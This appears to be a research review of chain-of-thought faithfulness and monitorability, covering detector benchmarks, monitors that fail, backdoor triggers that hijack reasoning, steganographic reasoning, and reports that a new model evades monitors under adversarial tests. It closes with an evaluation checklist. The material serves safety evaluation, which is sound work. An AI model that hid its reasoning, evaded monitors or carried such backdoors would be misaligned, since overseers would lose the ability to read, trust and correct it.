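Detectors need labelled examples, but nobody can directly observe which traces a model relied on. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces by visible signs, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and explanations that discuss only the chosen option. The traces came from four models answering questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts labelled the traces separately, discussed their disagreements, and discarded cases they could not settle.

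| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts considered the traces unfaithful for 23% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones. The correlation between correctness and the experts' label is 0.286, and the mutual information is 0.057 bits. Knowing whether an answer is correct therefore removes only about 6% of the uncertainty about the label.

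Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against these labels. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful traces caught, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows F1 averaged over the four subjects for the two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| LLM judge of the whole trace | 72 |
| LLM judge of each step | 64 |
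| Insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes | 52 |
| Track the answer's probability as the trace proceeds | 47 |
| Random guessing | 40 |
| Information gain | 38 |

Given the benchmark's overall share of unfaithful traces, flagging every trace would score about 49, so the results in the last three rows are poor. The information-gain detector measures how much more predictable the trace becomes once the question is known, and it doesn't use the answer. A trace written to justify a fixed answer is usually on topic, so it gets a high information-gain score. This result is therefore weak evidence about measures such as I(O; Z | X) that compare the trace with the output.

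The judges' lead is also hard to interpret. The judges and experts read the same visible signs, so they may be agreeing on what an unfaithful trace looks like, and both would accept a smooth justification written after the fact. Editing tests instead measure whether the answer depends on the trace, and when their results disagree with the labels, it isn't clear which is wrong. The judge of whole traces also did much worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 42 to 55.

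### Faithful traces and successful monitors

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that faithfulness is not evidence of monitorability, or vice versa. They support this with one case where a monitor failed and one where it succeeded.

The first experiment used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracked whether its trace identified a flaw. Suppressing this direction changed 15 of the model's 59 verdicts, while suppressing random directions changed 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence that the model used its stated reasoning (p = 0.051 for the verdicts). Three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They saw the code, the trace, the final answer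 and a reference answer, but their majority vote was right only 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same material, so the judges' failure reflects their limited competence at least as much as anything missing from the traces.

In the second case, the prompt stated that an authority endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether this had changed the answer in all 22 examples, though a perfect score on so few is consistent with a true accuracy of about 85%. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every changed answer was the endorsed one and every unchanged answer was correct. The test therefore could not detect any benefit from the trace. Seven attempts to locate the influence inside the model also failed, which leaves open whether the traces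 were faithful.

Evaluations should therefore report a monitor's score alongside that of a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning trace. If the two scores match, they are evidence about the outputs and not about the reasoning.

### Detectors from October 2026

**Stability of verdicts.** Mohammad and colleagues tested whether faithfulness detectors give stable verdicts when things that should not affect faithfulness change, such as the wording or language of a trace. They used 14,996 traces from eight model families. Every existing detector's AUC fell by at least 0.15 on new subjects, models or languages, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in another language. But over 80% of the disagreements between verdicts came from random seeds, not these changes.

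The paper's own detector, SIFT, tracks the model's hidden activations through the trace. It scored 0.72 on the paper's robustness measure, compared with 0.71 for an ensemble of four detector runs with different seeds, and gave no verdict on 51% of traces. An evaluator gains nearly as much by averaging several runs of an existing detector. A verdict from a single run is not very reliable.

**Testing the stated procedure.** In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) uses the procedure in a trace to predict the model's answer to a changed question. In one example, a farmer has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. In its trace, the model wrongly multiplies 16 by 3, then subtracts 3 and 4 and multiplies by the $2 price to get 82. If the model follows this procedure, it should answer 205 when the price rises to $5. It answered 450, which is evidence that it did not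 follow the procedure in its trace.

This method needs no answer key, and it catches errors in traces that contain no false equations, which made up two-thirds of the wrong traces. On 847 school mathematics problems, 60.6% of traces that passed were correct, compared with 31.6% of all traces. However, the method also rejected 45.5% of correct traces.

The only model tested was Llama 2 7B, which solved 28% of the full set of problems. It may fail the changed question for reasons unrelated to its first trace, so a rejection is weak evidence that the trace was unfaithful. A stronger model should make the test more informative. For reasoning without arithmetic, *Position* (2026) describes a similar check that changes the factors presented as decisive in the trace and tests whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

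**Hijacked traces.** *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for tampering in models that reason about images. An attacker can train such a model so that a mark in the image steers its trace towards a chosen wrong answer. The answer may well depend on the trace, so a test of whether the model needed its trace would find nothing wrong.

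Their detector, InertiaGuard, stops the trace after each sentence and asks for the model's current answer probabilities. For any stretch of the trace it then computes

belief inertia = (total entropy of the tokens) − (KL divergence between the later and earlier answer probabilities).

Suppose a stretch of the trace moves the model from 95% confidence in one of two answers to 95% confidence in the other, a KL divergence of 2.65 nats. An honest change of mind usually involves many uncertain words, perhaps 10 nats in total, so its belief inertia is 10 − 2.65 = 7.35. A memorised change might involve only 0.5 nats, which gives −2.15. InertiaGuard takes the lowest value over all stretches in which at least one word depends on the image, and flags the trace if that value is unusually low.

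The average AUC was 0.993 on the kinds of question the attacks were built for and 0.979 on others. A simpler monitor, which asked a capable model to read the question, image and trace, averaged 0.985 on the first group, so the advantage there is small. The user picks a false alarm rate, and the threshold is set using 50 clean traces. With so few traces, a threshold meant to give 5% could give a rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Even if the rate is exactly 5%, when one trace in 1,000 is hijacked there will be about 50 false alarms for every hijack caught.

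### Reasoning that a reader cannot extract

A trace can score highly on I(O; Z | X) and still be useless to a monitor because only the model can read it, as happened in one run of the equation-solving task. One way to detect this is to paraphrase the trace without changing its meaning and let the model continue from the paraphrase. If the answer changes far more often than it does when the model continues from the original trace, the model was probably relying on something in the wording that a reader would miss.

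*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares how readily models learn three skills. Models learned without much difficulty to hide a given message in ordinary text and to reason in an openly unreadable format. They had much more difficulty learning to reason step by step inside text that appears to be about something else, and under most conditions they did not learn it. The exception was a task that left unusually many arbitrary choices to hide information in. This is reassuring about current models, but the experiments disabled the reasoning trace and tested the skill in ordinary output, so they don't directly measure what a model could do in its trace.

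Traces can also become less useful without any code. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes a passage from the system card that describes the decrease as traces containing less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

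OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, although this finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, so a model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse.

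Whether a model needs its reasoning trace also depends on its architecture. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains that a single pass through a standard model allows only a fixed number of computation steps, so longer searches require writing down intermediate results. Astra uses a looped design, which can repeat layers before producing a word. The more a model can compute between words, the fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would take this approach further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

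### A checklist

Li and colleagues recommend marking each link between the model, its trace, its output and the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. The tests below check these links, starting with tests that need only sampled outputs.

1. **Do the answers vary?** Sample each prompt several times. If the answer is always the same, a low I(O; Z | X) says nothing about whether the trace matters.
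2. **Does the trace predict the answer?** Estimate I(O; Z | X). A value near zero with varied answers suggests that something else determines them, while a high value leaves both causal pictures open.
3. **Can someone else read it?** Have a different model predict the answer from the trace, then paraphrase the trace and repeat. A large loss from either change points to information that a monitor may not be able to use.
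4. **Does the answer depend on the trace?** Replace steps with plausible alternatives and let the model continue. Subtract how often the answer changes when the model continues from the unedited trace, since some changes are only sampling noise.
5. **Does the trace leave out an influence?** Add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases where it changes the answer, and count how many traces mention it. This covers only the influences someone thought to test.
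6. **Do the stated reasons hold elsewhere?** Change a fact that the trace calls decisive and compare the new answer with what the stated reasoning implies. Repeat the question, because a weak model may simply make a new mistake.
7. **Can a monitor catch the behaviour that matters?** Use held-out cases with known labels, and report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately. Include a monitor that sees only the output.
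8. **Could someone have tampered with the model?** For models from an untrusted source, look for abrupt and unusually confident turns in the trace. Set the threshold on several hundred clean traces from the same task.

Steps 4 to 6 bear most directly on whether the trace is faithful, and step 7 on whether it is useful for monitoring. All of these steps need to be repeated for each new version of the model.
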